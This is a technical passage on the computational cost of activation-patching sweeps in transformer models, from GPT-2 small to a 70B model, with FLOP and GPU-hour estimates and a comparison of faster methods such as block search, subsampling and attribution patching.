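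GPT-2 small has 720 head outputs across five positions, and each is a site to test on 120 prompt pairs. Each round finishes testing six sites on all 120 pairs. The first round takes 720 runs to test every site once and another 6 × 119 = 714 to finish the top six. Ten rounds take 13,800 runs and finish 60 sites, while a full sweep takes 86,400 runs. If the right 60 sites were known in advance, testing only those would take 7,200.

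The scheme does not approximate anything for the sites it completes, but it has only partial results for the others. It works best when important sites have large effects on many pairs. The site that responds to one name in six has only a one-in-six chance of showing its effect in the first round, and it may wait many rounds before the scheme completes it. If the experimenter continues to the end, the scheme covers every site on every pair and saves nothing. (Kramár and colleagues also test random sets of sites on random pairs, while Zhang and colleagues learn corrections to gradient estimates from earlier prompts.)

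## Computation and GPU time, from GPT-2 small to 70B

One pass through the 70B model takes several hundred times as much arithmetic as one through GPT-2 small, so two sweeps with the same pass count can take very different amounts of computation. Computation is usually measured in FLOPs. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

### One forward pass

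Nearly all the arithmetic in a transformer consists of multiplying activations by weights. For each token, the model multiplies each weight by one number and adds the product to a running sum, which makes 2 FLOPs per parameter. For a model with N parameters and a prompt of T tokens,

FLOPs per pass ≈ 2 × N × T

A forward pass on the 15-token prompt takes about 3.7 billion FLOPs in GPT-2 small and 2.1 trillion in the 70B model. Overwriting an activation adds almost no computation.

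The rule leaves out the part of attention that multiplies activations by each other rather than by weights, which happens when a head compares queries with keys and adds up the values. In a model with L layers and a residual stream of width d, this part takes about 4 × L × d × T² FLOPs, or half that if the software skips comparisons with later tokens. Nanda likewise splits the runtime of a pass into a part that grows as L × d² × T and a part that grows as L × d × T².

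For a 15-token prompt, the attention part adds 0.2% to the arithmetic of a forward pass in GPT-2 small and 0.03% in the 70B model. For 1,024 tokens, it adds 15% in GPT-2 small and 2% in the 70B model. It takes as much arithmetic as multiplying by the layers' weights when the prompt has about 6 × d tokens, which is 49,152 in the 70B model. The estimates below leave it out.

In mixture-of-experts models, the computation per token depends only on the parameters used for that token. Mixtral 8x7B has about 47 billion parameters but uses about 13 billion per token, so a forward pass takes little more than a quarter of the computation of a dense model with 47 billion parameters. The GPUs still have to hold all 47 billion in memory.

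### Growth with model size

A larger model has more sites to patch, and each patched run also takes more computation. A standard layer has about 12 × d² weights, 4 × d² in attention and 8 × d² in the MLP, so a pass takes about 24 × L × d² × T FLOPs. With 4 × d neurons per layer, a sweep over every neuron at every position has 4 × L × d × T sites. Multiplying the two gives

FLOPs per neuron sweep ≈ 96 × L² × d³ × T²

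The computation therefore grows with the square of the number of layers and the cube of the width. Going from GPT-2 small to the 70B model at the same prompt length multiplies it by

(80 / 12)² × (8,192 / 768)³ ≈ 54,000

Using the models' full parameter counts lowers this to about 40,000 (71 times as many sites and 565 times as much computation per pass). The formula leaves out the table of token vectors, which makes up almost a third of GPT-2 small but very little of the 70B model.

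Nanda assumes that heads are always 64 numbers wide. The number of heads then also grows as L × d, so a head sweep would grow as fast as a neuron sweep. The 70B model's heads are 128 numbers wide, twice the width of GPT-2 small's, so it has half as many heads as it would at a width of 64. A head sweep therefore takes about 20,000 times as much computation as on GPT-2 small. For a sweep over whole layers, the factor is about 3,800.

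### The cost on the 15-token pair

The table assumes a speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOPs per second, about 40% of an Nvidia H100 GPU's peak rate with 16-bit numbers. At this speed, one GPU performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ useful FLOPs in an hour (one GPU-hour). The pass counts include the two baseline runs.

| Sites | GPT-2 small, passes | FLOPs | GPU time | 70B, passes | FLOPs | GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
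| Layers, all positions together | 14 | 5.2 × 10¹⁰ | 0.0001 seconds | 82 | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ | 0.4 seconds |
| Layers, each position | 182 | 6.8 × 10¹¹ | 0.002 seconds | 1,202 | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 6 seconds |
| Heads, all positions together | 146 | 5.4 × 10¹¹ | 0.001 seconds | 5,122 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 27 seconds |
| Heads, each position | 2,162 | 8.0 × 10¹² | 0.02 seconds | 76,802 | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 7 minutes |
| Neurons, all positions together | 36,866 | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 0.3 seconds | 2,621,442 | 5.5 × 10¹⁸ | 3.8 hours |
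| Neurons, each position | 552,962 | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | 5 seconds | 39,321,602 | 8.3 × 10¹⁹ | 57 hours |

Patching every head of the 70B model at every position takes about 7 GPU-minutes of arithmetic. The neuron sweep takes 57 GPU-hours for one prompt pair and about 5,700 for 100 pairs. In the running example, only the last five positions can have an effect, which reduces these figures to 19 and 1,900 GPU-hours. The patched runs are independent, so an experimenter can divide them among any number of GPUs. With 100 GPUs, the 5,700 GPU-hours would take a little over two days.

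The same speed gives times for other sweeps of the 70B model:

- Patching every active sparse-autoencoder feature and error term at the five positions takes at most 7 GPU-minutes, if 100 features are active per layer and position in each run.
- Patching all pairs of heads, with all positions together, takes 19 GPU-hours.
- Patching every edge takes 58 GPU-hours with all positions together and 289 with the five positions separate.
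- Sweeping every neuron at every position on 875 prompt pairs, the number needed to keep chance averages below 0.1 logits in the earlier example, takes about 50,000 GPU-hours.

Some published sweeps take little GPU time. Todd and colleagues' head sweep on Llama 2 70B took 128,125 passes per task on prompts of about 90 tokens, which is 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, or just over one GPU-hour. The smallest complete neuron sweep of Pythia-12B on the seven-token Barcelona prompt takes about 20 GPU-minutes. In Nanda's example, patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL takes about 90 seconds. He estimates that attribution patching would be 30,000 times faster there, since it needs only about as much computation as four forward passes.

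### Long prompts

Doubling the prompt length doubles both the number of positions to patch and the computation in each pass, so the total computation grows with the square of the prompt length. A 1,024-token prompt is 68 times as long as the running example, and a neuron sweep over it takes about 4,700 times as much computation.

For the 70B model, this sweep covers the 2.7 billion neuron sites counted by Kramár and colleagues. Each pass takes 1.43 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, so the whole sweep takes about 3.85 × 10²³ FLOPs. At the speed assumed above, that is 267,000 GPU-hours, or 11 days on 1,000 GPUs, for a single prompt pair.

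This is about two thirds of the computation used to train Chinchilla. Training takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, with 2 for the forward pass and 4 for the backward pass. Nanda also estimates that the backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOPs. The sweep would process 2.7 trillion tokens, almost twice as many, but without backward passes. A second prompt pair would bring the total above the training computation.

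The other sweeps on 1,024 tokens take much less GPU time. For the 70B model, patching every layer at every position takes 8 GPU-hours and patching every head takes 522. The neuron sweep of GPT-2 small takes 7 GPU-hours.

Computation grows with the square of prompt length only if the number of patched positions grows with the prompt. If two 1,024-token prompts differ only in their last five tokens, the neuron sweep of the 70B model needs to patch only those five positions, which takes about 1,300 GPU-hours when every run processes the whole prompt. Patching each neuron at all positions together takes about 260 GPU-hours. In both cases, computation grows in proportion to prompt length. On prompts far longer than 49,152 tokens, comparisons between positions make up most of the computation in each pass, so the computation for a sweep over every position grows with the cube of prompt length.

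### Loading the weights

These times assume that the GPU is always busy with arithmetic, but it often has to wait while weights move from its main memory to its arithmetic units. In 16-bit numbers, the 70B model's weights take up 140 gigabytes. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes per second, so reading all the weights once takes 42 milliseconds of GPU time, while the arithmetic for one 15-token prompt takes only 5 milliseconds. Running the 39.3 million patched prompts one by one would therefore take about 460 GPU-hours instead of 57.

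Batching removes most of this waiting. The GPU reads each weight once and applies it to every prompt in the batch, so eight prompts of 15 tokens take 42 milliseconds for reading and 42 for arithmetic. With larger batches, arithmetic takes longer than reading. The two times are equal at about 120 tokens for a model of any size, because both are proportional to the number of weights. A single 1,024-token prompt is well above that point. In practice, GPUs often need batches of more than 120 tokens to reach 40% of their peak rate.

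The model processes each copy of the prompt in a batch independently, so each copy can have a different patch. One copy might have the first neuron of layer 7 overwritten, and the next copy the second neuron. The results match those of separate runs apart from rounding. Batching saves no arithmetic, so once the GPU is fully busy, doubling the batch doubles the time.

The CPU also delays small models, because it needs some time to start each GPU operation, however small the operation is. Zhang and Wang report that attribution patching on GPT-2 small took 0.4 seconds per prompt on an Nvidia L40S GPU. For a 15-token prompt, this is about 1,000 times as long as the arithmetic would take at even a tenth of the speed assumed in the table. The table's times for GPT-2 small are therefore unrealistic unless the experimenter uses very large batches. They also leave out loading the model, which takes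 longer than most of these sweeps.

### Memory and several GPUs

The 70B model's weights take up 140 gigabytes and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least two H100s. If each GPU holds half of the layers, one is idle while the other works, unless the software has them process different batches at the same time. If the software instead splits every layer between the GPUs, both work at the same time but must exchange results in each layer.

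Stored activations take little space on short prompts. The clean values of all 39.3 million neuron sites take up 79 megabytes at 16 bits each, and a 1,024-token prompt raises the total to 5.4 gigabytes.

The batch's working memory can matter more. GPT-2 small produces 50,257 scores at each position of a 1,024-token prompt, or about 206 megabytes per prompt at 32 bits. The scores for a batch of 400 such prompts would fill an H100's memory. Computing scores only at the final token avoids this. Unlike attribution patching, which needs the activations of earlier layers for its backward pass, a patched run doesn't have to keep them.

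Higher precision increases both memory and time. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, values between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart. If the logits are in this range, an effect of 0.01 can disappear in rounding. Computing the logits more precisely helps, but earlier layers round their results too.

Zhang and colleagues used 32-bit numbers to measure the exact effects of single neurons. To check for rounding error, they recalculated only the last step of the reference measurements at 64 bits. This reduced the measured benefit of their method for correcting gradient estimates from 10.9% to 4.1% on one task with Qwen3-14B. Rounding at 32 bits can therefore matter when a comparison depends on very small effects. The 70B model takes up 280 gigabytes with 32-bit weights and needs at least four H100s.

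### Measured neuron sweeps

Zhang and colleagues timed patched runs, sweeping over the neurons of one layer at a time. They patched all 14,336 neurons in each tested layer of Gemma 2 9B. For Qwen3-32B, the table shows partial sweeps, the largest covering 62% of the 25,600 neurons in a layer. They used the name task, fact completion and subject-verb agreement.

| Model and task | L40S GPUs | Patched runs per layer | Seconds per layer | GPU-milliseconds per run |
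|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, names | 1 | 14,336 | 125 | 8.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, facts | 1 | 14,336 | 53 | 3.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, agreement | 1 | 14,336 | 69 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, names | 4 | 15,552 | 325 | 84 |
| Qwen3-32B, facts | 4 | 15,920 | 158 | 40 |
| Qwen3-32B, agreement | 4 | 6,672 | 67 | 40 |

The times are averages over several prompts and three layers per model. They exclude loading the model, and the Qwen3-32B times include a gradient estimate that takes about a second.

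Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers. If the other layers took as long as the tested ones, patching all 602,112 neurons would take 37 to 90 minutes on one GPU. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers, so patching its 1.6 million neurons would take 4.5 to 9.5 hours on four GPUs, or 18 to 38 GPU-hours. Zhang and colleagues did not run either whole-model sweep.

They also do not state which token positions they patched or how long the prompts were. A complete sweep had one run per neuron, so each run must have patched the neuron at either one position or several at once. Patching five positions separately would take five times as long.

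Qwen3-32B has about 3.5 times as many parameters as Gemma 2 9B, but each patched run took about ten times as much GPU time. Each run took roughly two and a half times as long in elapsed time, although four GPUs were available instead of one. This would make sense if the GPUs spent much of the time waiting for each other. Qwen3-32B probably needed four GPUs because its 32-bit weights take up about 130 gigabytes, and an L40S has 48 gigabytes of memory.

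If the prompts had about 15 tokens, the runs on Gemma 2 9B reached 3 to 7 × 10¹³ FLOPs per second, a thirteenth to a fifth of the speed assumed for the 70B model. The L40S is a slower GPU than the H100, and 32-bit arithmetic is slower on both. Zhang and colleagues also patched heads of Qwen3-8B on an H100, where 1,600 runs in batches of 16 took 13.98 seconds, or 8.7 milliseconds per run. The H100 was therefore no faster than the L40S on a model of similar size, probably in large part because they had switched off its faster, less precise mode for 32-bit numbers.

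Multiplying the GPU time per run measured for Qwen3-32B by the ratio of parameters gives a rough estimate of 84 to 178 milliseconds per run for the 70B model. The 39.3 million neuron runs would then take 900 to 1,900 GPU-hours on L40S GPUs, 16 to 34 times the figure of 57 GPU-hours. This assumes 15-token prompts and no extra waiting from spreading the larger model over more GPUs. Patching only the five positions that can have an effect would take 300 to 650 GPU-hours.

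### Other timings

*When Attribution Patching Lies* also gives a much larger estimate, about 25 GPU-days per task for Llama 3.1 8B, but this is for integrated gradients calculated separately for each head, not for activation patching. With ten steps for each of the model's 1,024 heads, the method takes 10,240 forward and backward passes per prompt, equivalent to about 30,000 forward passes. Patching every head directly takes 1,024 patched runs per prompt and gives the exact effects that the gradients approximate. At the same speed, it would take about 20 GPU-hours per task.

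Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, timed activation patching on a batch of 32 prompts from the name task, using their NNsight library on a machine with H100 GPUs. It took 0.07 seconds on GPT-2 XL, 0.23 on Gemma 7B and 0.34 on Llama 3.1 8B, which is about 10 milliseconds per prompt for Llama. At that rate, patching every head of Llama 3.1 8B at 15 positions would take less than three minutes for one prompt.

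The choice of library made little difference on the two larger models. On GPT-2 XL, however, TransformerLens took 0.21 seconds, almost three times as long as NNsight. It took the same time on Gemma 7B, which has about five times as many parameters. This suggests that fixed delays, not arithmetic, accounted for most of the time on GPT-2 XL. TransformerLens also took three to four times as long to load the larger models, about 21 seconds instead of 6, but a sweep loads the model only once.

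Studying longer answers takes far more computation. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) tests how reasoning before the answer affects whether a model follows instructions. It patches the attention output, MLP output and residual stream in every layer of four models, the smallest of which has only 1.7 billion parameters, over 215 test cases. After each patch, the model could write up to 4,096 tokens, which can take 4,096 forward passes. The experiments took between a few hours and about a day per model on one A100-class GPU.

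Generating text also makes the GPU wait for weights more often. Storing the keys and values of earlier tokens lets a model process only the newest token, but it still has to read all its weights for each one. Patching three sites in each of the 70B model's 80 layers and generating 4,096 tokens each time would take about 6 GPU-minutes of arithmetic. Reading the weights would take more than 11 GPU-hours if the experimenter ran the patches one by one. Batching the 240 patched copies would again remove most of this waiting, if their stored keys and values fit into memory.

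### Hosted models

A researcher without enough GPUs can patch a model that someone else hosts. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) for this purpose. A user writes the experiment with NNsight, which sends it to a server where the model is already loaded. The server can compute the logit difference and return only that number, which avoids sending the activations over the network.

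Tests of the service used OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Remote patching added a roughly constant delay across model sizes, while the time to load a model locally grew almost in proportion to its size. In these tests, the service saved time for models with at least 3 billion parameters.

A sweep loads the model once but may need tens of thousands of patched runs, so a delay on each request could add up to far more than the loading time. If each request took one extra second, 76,800 separate requests for the head sweep of the 70B model would add 21 hours to 7 GPU-minutes of arithmetic. NNsight sessions can avoid this by combining many runs into one request. Batching the patched prompts within each run reduces the delay further.

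Hosting matters most for models that do not fit on one machine. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues cite a 530-billion-parameter model, which needs a terabyte of GPU memory spread over several machines. NDIF can split such models between GPUs, and the same researchers ran a pilot programme with Llama 3.1 405B. That model has 126 layers of 128 heads, so patching every head at 15 positions takes about 242,000 runs. At the speed assumed for the 70B model, the arithmetic for these runs takes about two GPU-hours.

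Research on model internals has mostly used much smaller models. In a survey of 184 papers, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that the median openly released model of 2024 was 10.3 times as large as the median model that researchers studied, up from 2.7 times in 2019 and 2020. They attribute part of the gap to the difficulty of running large models. Users of the service they describe take turns on each shared model, so a neuron sweep that takes dozens of GPU-hours could keep others waiting unless the experimenter splits it into shorter requests.

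## Ways to run fewer or shorter passes

The GPU times so far assume that every patched run sends the whole prompt through every layer. Most of that arithmetic repeats a baseline run, because a patch changes nothing in earlier layers or at earlier positions. An experimenter can store those parts of the baseline run, compute only the rest, and get the same result. Patching many sites together or estimating effects from gradients saves more computation, but both can miss sites that a complete sweep would find.

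### Restarting from the baseline run

Suppose one neuron in layer 30 of the 70B model is patched at position 13 of the running example. Updating the residual stream at that position takes one addition. The model then has to compute layers 31 to 80 at positions 13, 14 and 15. The heads in those layers also read keys and values from positions 1 to 12, which are the same as in the baseline run and can be reused. The patched run therefore computes 50 of 80 layers at 3 of 15 positions, an eighth of a full pass.

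A neuron patch leaves 39.5 of the 80 layers to compute on average. If all 15 positions need testing, it also leaves an average of 8 positions to compute. Computing only these layers and positions cuts the arithmetic to about a quarter, and the neuron sweep from 57 GPU-hours to 15. The running example saves more because only patches at positions 11 to 15 can have an effect, and these leave an average of 3 positions to compute.

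| Neuron sweep of the 70B model | Patched runs | Share of a full pass | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 positions, full passes | 39.3 million | 100% | 57 |
| 5 positions, full passes | 13.1 million | 100% | 19 |
| 5 positions, reusing earlier positions | 13.1 million | 20% | 3.8 |
| 5 positions, reusing earlier positions and layers | 13.1 million | 10% | 1.9 |

Reuse saves the most compute when two long prompts differ only near the end. For two 1,024-token prompts that differ in the last five tokens, the neuron sweep takes about 1,300 GPU-hours with full passes. With reuse it takes about 2 GPU-hours, as in the running example, because the model processes the shared opening only once.

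### What the software supports

TransformerLens' `transformer_lens.cache.key_value_cache` module stores the keys and values of earlier tokens for every layer. A user can freeze this cache so that later runs read from it without changing it, which the documentation suggests for running many inputs with the same opening. Each of these runs then processes only the tokens after the shared opening.

Skipping earlier layers requires software that can start a run partway through the model. In TransformerLens, the older model class, HookedTransformer, reimplements each model's forward pass and has an option to start from a stored residual stream. The library now recommends TransformerBridge, which does not reimplement the models and runs older code through a compatibility layer. Running a few patches with and without the shortcut before a long sweep is a useful check that the scores match.

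The time saved is usually smaller than the arithmetic saved. Prompts in one batch can all skip the same work only if their patches share a layer and position. The running example has 80 × 5 = 400 combinations of layer and position. Each contains 32,768 neurons, enough for large batches, but only 64 heads and one layer output.

A sweep over whole layers at these five positions needs 400 runs, which take about 2 seconds of GPU time as full passes in large batches. Restarting each run separately at its patched layer skips arithmetic but takes longer, about 8 seconds in total. This is because the GPU has to read half of the model's weights on average for every patch, which takes 21 milliseconds. Custom code could avoid these repeated reads by adding each patched copy to the batch at the layer where its patch occurs.

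Memory can also limit the saving. For a 1,024-token prompt, the 70B model's keys and values take up 2.7 gigabytes at 16 bits. All copies in a batch can share one set, but software that stores a separate set for each of 400 copies needs more than a terabyte.

At the speeds Zhang and colleagues measured, the five-position sweep would take 300 to 650 GPU-hours with full passes. Cutting the arithmetic tenfold would reduce this to 30 to 65 GPU-hours, if running time fell in proportion.

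### Searching from coarse to fine

Experimenters can also avoid most of the patches. Nanda suggests patching a head at all positions together and testing positions separately only for the heads that matter, and likewise patching whole layers before splitting them into heads. In the 70B model, such a search might go as follows:

1. Patch the attention output of each layer at all positions together, which takes 80 runs.
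2. Patch every head in the eight layers with the largest effects, which takes 8 × 64 = 512 runs.
3. Patch the 20 strongest heads at each of the five positions, which takes 100 runs.

The total is 692 runs, compared with 25,600 for every head at each of those positions. A search for neurons could begin with 80 runs that patch whole MLPs, then test the strongest eight at each position (40 runs), and finally patch every neuron in the ten strongest combinations of layer and position (327,680 runs). This takes 327,800 runs, 40 times fewer than the complete sweep, and about half an hour of GPU time with full passes. Nearly all of the runs are in the last step, so the total depends mainly on how many MLPs the experimenter splits into neurons.

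The search misses sites whose effects cancel within a group. If one head in a layer raises the logit difference by 0.5 and another lowers it by 0.5, patching the layer's whole attention output may barely change the logit difference. The search then never splits that layer, although it contains two of the most important heads. Partial cancellation can have the same result, because a layer with head effects of +0.5 and −0.4 ranks below a layer in which one head has an effect of 0.2.

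Layer 10 of GPT-2 small has such a mixture on the name task. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, it contains a head that copies the correct name to the output and one of the two heads that make that name less likely.

Patching groups can also reveal effects that a single-site sweep misses, such as a majority vote among three heads in the same layer. When a group has a large effect but none of its members does on its own, the next step is to test pairs.

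### The best size for a block

Groups do not have to follow the structure of the model. The experimenter can divide S sites into blocks of B sites each, patch every block once, and then patch the sites one at a time in the blocks that have an effect. The first step takes S / B runs. If k sites matter and each is in a different block, the second step takes k × B runs, for a total of

runs = S / B + k × B

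Larger blocks make the first step shorter and the second longer. The total is smallest when the two are equal, at B = √(S / k), where

runs = 2 × √(k × S)

For the 39.3 million neuron sites of the 70B model and k = 100, the best block size is about 627 sites. Each of the two steps takes about 62,700 runs, so the search takes about 125,000 runs instead of 39.3 million. At full length, this takes 11 GPU-minutes instead of 57 GPU-hours. Skipping the ten positions that cannot matter lowers the total to about 72,000 runs.

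The number of important sites, k, is unknown in advance, but a poor guess does little harm because blocks twice or half the best size need only 25% more runs. The total grows slowly with k, and finding 10,000 important sites would take about 1.25 million runs.

The calculation assumes that a block with an important site stands out from the others, which depends on the other 626 sites in it. If their effects vary randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 0.001, their sum typically differs from zero by about 0.025, so an effect of 0.1 is easy to see. If every unimportant site has an effect of +0.001, every block has a total of about 0.63 before any important site is counted. An important site with an effect of 0.1 then raises its block's total only to 0.73, and one with an effect of −0.6 lowers it to about 0.03, which makes the block look unimportant.

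### Blocks, Hierarchical and Subsampling

Kramár and colleagues tested three methods that patch sites in groups. All three rely on additivity, the assumption that the effect of patching a group is approximately the sum of its members' separate effects.

Blocks is the method just described, with sites assigned to blocks at random. It patches every site in the block with the largest effect, then does the same for the next block, and so on until the budget runs out. Random assignment makes it unlikely that two particular sites hide each other's effects. With 62,700 blocks and 100 important sites, the chance that at least two of the important sites share a block is only about 8%, whereas heads in the same layer always share a group in a coarse-to-fine search. An experimenter who suspects that the search missed a site can also shuffle the sites and repeat the first step.

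Random blocks mix layers, which causes two problems. A block of 627 sites from all over the 70B model almost certainly includes some in the first few layers, so a run can reuse hardly any of the baseline. An early patch can also act through a site that the same run overwrites in a later layer, which breaks additivity. Keeping each block within one layer and position avoids both problems, but makes sites with opposite effects in the same layer more likely to share a block.

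Hierarchical groups the blocks into larger blocks, and those into larger ones again. It repeatedly splits the block with the largest measured effect. Kramár and colleagues split each block into three, based on the case where only one site has any effect. Finding that site takes b runs at each of log_b(S) levels, or

b × ln S / ln b

The number of runs is smallest at b = 2.72, and the nearest whole number is 3. Among 39.3 million sites, the search would take 16 levels of three runs each, or 48 runs in total. With 100 important sites, it would take at most about 3,700 runs, compared with 125,000 for single-level blocks.

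These figures require additivity to hold for groups of 13 million neurons, a third of the model, and it is unlikely to hold at that size. Kramár and colleagues started from smaller groups. They tried 2 to 12 levels, so their largest blocks had between 9 and 531,441 sites.

Subsampling patches a different random set of sites in every run, including each site with probability p. The estimated effect of a site is the average result of the runs that patched it minus the average result of the runs that did not. Every run therefore adds information about every site.

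Suppose effects are additive, k sites have equal effects, and all others have none. The standard error after m runs is then √(k / m) times the effect of one important site. With k = 100 and 5,000 runs, the error is about a seventh of that effect, so most of the 100 sites should rank near the top even among 39.3 million. Smaller effects at other sites would add to the error.

Kramár and colleagues also derive that when pairs of sites interact, the estimate for a site is off by p times the sum of its interactions with all other sites. For example, if a site has an effect of 0.1 and its interactions add up to −5, its estimated effect is 0.05 with p = 0.01 and −0.05 with p = 0.03. In their experiments, values of p above 0.03 consistently did worse.

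Blocks and Hierarchical need a new set of runs for each prompt pair, so if one pair takes 125,000 runs, 100 pairs take 12.5 million. Subsampling can draw a new pair for every run and estimate the average effect directly. Kramár and colleagues recommend Blocks for a single pair, because its results are easy to interpret, and Subsampling for many pairs.

In tests on the Pythia models, finding the sites with the largest effects took fewer forward passes with all three methods than with patching sites one at a time in random order, but more than with attribution patching. These counts include the single-site runs that confirm each candidate. The comparison somewhat favoured the grouping methods, because the researchers tried several settings for each and kept the one that needed the fewest passes.

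### Attribution patching

Attribution patching replaces the patched runs with a gradient, which gives the rate at which the output measure changes as an activation changes. For one site, the estimate is

effect ≈ (clean value − corrupted value) × gradient on the corrupted run

When the site is a list of numbers, the experimenter multiplies the difference between each number's clean and corrupted values by that number's gradient, then adds up the products. The values come from one clean and one corrupted forward pass, and the gradients for all sites come from a single backward pass on the corrupted prompt. Each prompt pair therefore takes three passes, whether the experimenter wants estimates for 80 layers or 39.3 million neuron sites.

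In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 25 heads, patching every head separately at each of 100 tokens takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes the equivalent of four, which gives Nanda's figure of a 30,000-fold saving.

He calls this comparison "somewhat unfair" because an experimenter could patch more cleverly, such as from coarse to fine. If a search split the eight strongest layers into heads and the 20 strongest heads into positions, it would need 48 + 200 + 2,000 = 2,248 runs. Attribution patching would then take only about 560 times less compute, compared with about 7,500 times less than a complete sweep that reuses the baseline run.

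For the neuron sweep of the 70B model, attribution patching takes about 21 milliseconds of arithmetic per prompt pair. Nanda suggests using it to choose candidates and then patching those exactly, as do Kramár and colleagues. Exact patches for the top 1,000 neurons would add about 5 seconds and show which of their effects the gradient overestimated. Underestimates are more serious because a site with an underestimated effect may be left off the candidate list and never patched exactly.

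### Where the estimates go wrong

The estimate treats the model as linear around the corrupted run. Nanda found this approximation reasonable for small activations, such as head outputs, and poor for large ones, such as the residual stream. Gradients therefore work best for small units, which need the most passes to patch exactly because there are so many of them.

Kramár and colleagues identified two common reasons why attribution patching misses important sites. The first is saturated attention. When a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, a small change in its query or key has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero even though the actual patch may be large enough to move the attention elsewhere. They correct for this by calculating the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the later steps. Doing this for all queries and keys takes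 less computation than two forward passes.

The second problem is cancellation. Suppose a site adds 1.0 to the output directly and removes 0.9 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient estimates the indirect part as −1.0, it is only 11% off, but the estimated total is zero. To find such sites, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. On the 70B model, the 80 extra backward passes take as much compute as 160 forward passes, or about half that if the software reuses intermediate results.

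Even with both corrections, the method missed a small minority of the important sites in their tests on single prompt pairs. It also did notably worse on the name task when they used denoising instead of noising, and they had no satisfactory explanation. This matters for the running example, which uses denoising.

Zhang and Wang measured the errors for five model families, mainly on attention heads. They averaged the error over the five components with the largest true effects and divided it by the range of true effects. For attribution patching, the result was 18% for GPT-2 and 20% for Llama 3.1 8B on the name task. On prompts that ask for facts, it was 53% for Llama 3.1 8B and 69% for Pythia-410M.

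One head in GPT-2 has the seventh-largest true effect on the name task, but attribution patching underestimates that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks the head 27th. Running exact patches on only the top 20 heads in that ranking would miss it. Patching the top 30 would include it and still take far fewer runs than patching all 144.

Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the way later layers respond, not to the patched component. This suggests that recalculating only the attention weights cannot remove all of the error. They propose a correction that also uses the gradient's rate of change. With five steps per head, the correction lowered the error for Llama 3.1 8B on the name task from 20% to 3.5%.

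However, their correction must be calculated separately for each component, and an exact patch also takes only one run per component. Zhang and colleagues found that one such calculation took about as long as 15 exact patches, although they batched the patches and not the calculations. For measuring the effect of a single site, patching it is usually faster and more accurate.

### Adding a few exact runs

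Zhang and colleagues use exact patches to correct the estimates for unpatched neurons too. On a single prompt, attribution patching often errs in the same direction for many neurons, so they patch 64 neurons with estimates of different sizes, take the median error, and add it to the estimates for all unpatched neurons. They then use another 192 runs to replace the largest remaining estimates with exact effects.

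The table gives their results for the name task on 30 prompts in Gemma 2 9B, where each layer has 14,336 neurons. The error is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute effects. The figures are lower than Zhang and Wang's partly because the measure differs and partly because single neurons behave more linearly than heads.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
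| Attribution patching alone | 1.47% | 0.29 |
| With exact patches for the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.61 |
| With gradient-change corrections for 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.69 |
| With 64 sampled neurons and 192 of the largest estimates | 0.95% | 2.69 |
| Complete sweep | 0% | 125.24 |

The 256 exact runs cut the error by about a third compared with attribution patching alone, and took about a fiftieth as long as a complete sweep. At that rate, patching the whole model would take about two minutes instead of nearly an hour and a half.

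The sample has to represent the neurons that remain unpatched. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates, the final error on the name task was nearly twice as large as with no correction.

The time the method saves also depends on the accuracy required. In a larger test with 100 prompts per task, reaching 1% error on the name task took 2,416 runs and 16 seconds per layer with exact patches alone, compared with 2 seconds with the sampled correction. For subject-verb agreement, 32 exact patches were enough and took less than half a second. For facts, the sampled correction reduced the error only to 1.2%.

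The same researchers tried to reuse errors from earlier prompts, this time for attention heads. They made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 prompts, averaged the error for each head they had measured, and used these averages to correct the estimated average effects on 100 new prompts. This lowered the error by 75% to 79% for factual prompts but raised it by 52% for the name task in Qwen2.5-7B. The increase was probably because they had measured heads mainly on prompts with large estimates, where the errors were not typical.

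### What still requires a complete sweep

All of these error figures come from comparisons with exact patching. Kramár and colleagues used mostly single prompt pairs because exact patching takes so much computation. The evidence for the faster methods is therefore limited to a few tasks and, in these studies, to models of up to 32 billion parameters.

Exact patches at a random sample of sites are enough to estimate attribution patching's average error, but they rarely find its worst underestimates. Suppose attribution patching seriously underestimates ten of the 13.1 million neuron sites in the running example. A random sample of 1,000 sites has less than a 0.1% chance of including any of them.

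Kramár and colleagues offer a statistical check that takes fewer runs. After removing the 1,024 sites with the highest estimates, they patch random subsets of the rest and calculate an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the effect of any single remaining site. The limit falls with more runs. The method assumes that the effects of sites approximately add, so strong interactions can make the limit wrong, and it does not identify the remaining sites' individual effects.

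An experimenter who wants only the strongest sites can usually accept this. A complete sweep is necessary to show, without relying on additivity, that no other single site has an effect above a given size. It is also necessary to test a fast method on a new kind of model, site or task, but that sweep can cover a few layers and prompts, as Zhang and colleagues' did, and the experimenter can use the fast method for the rest.
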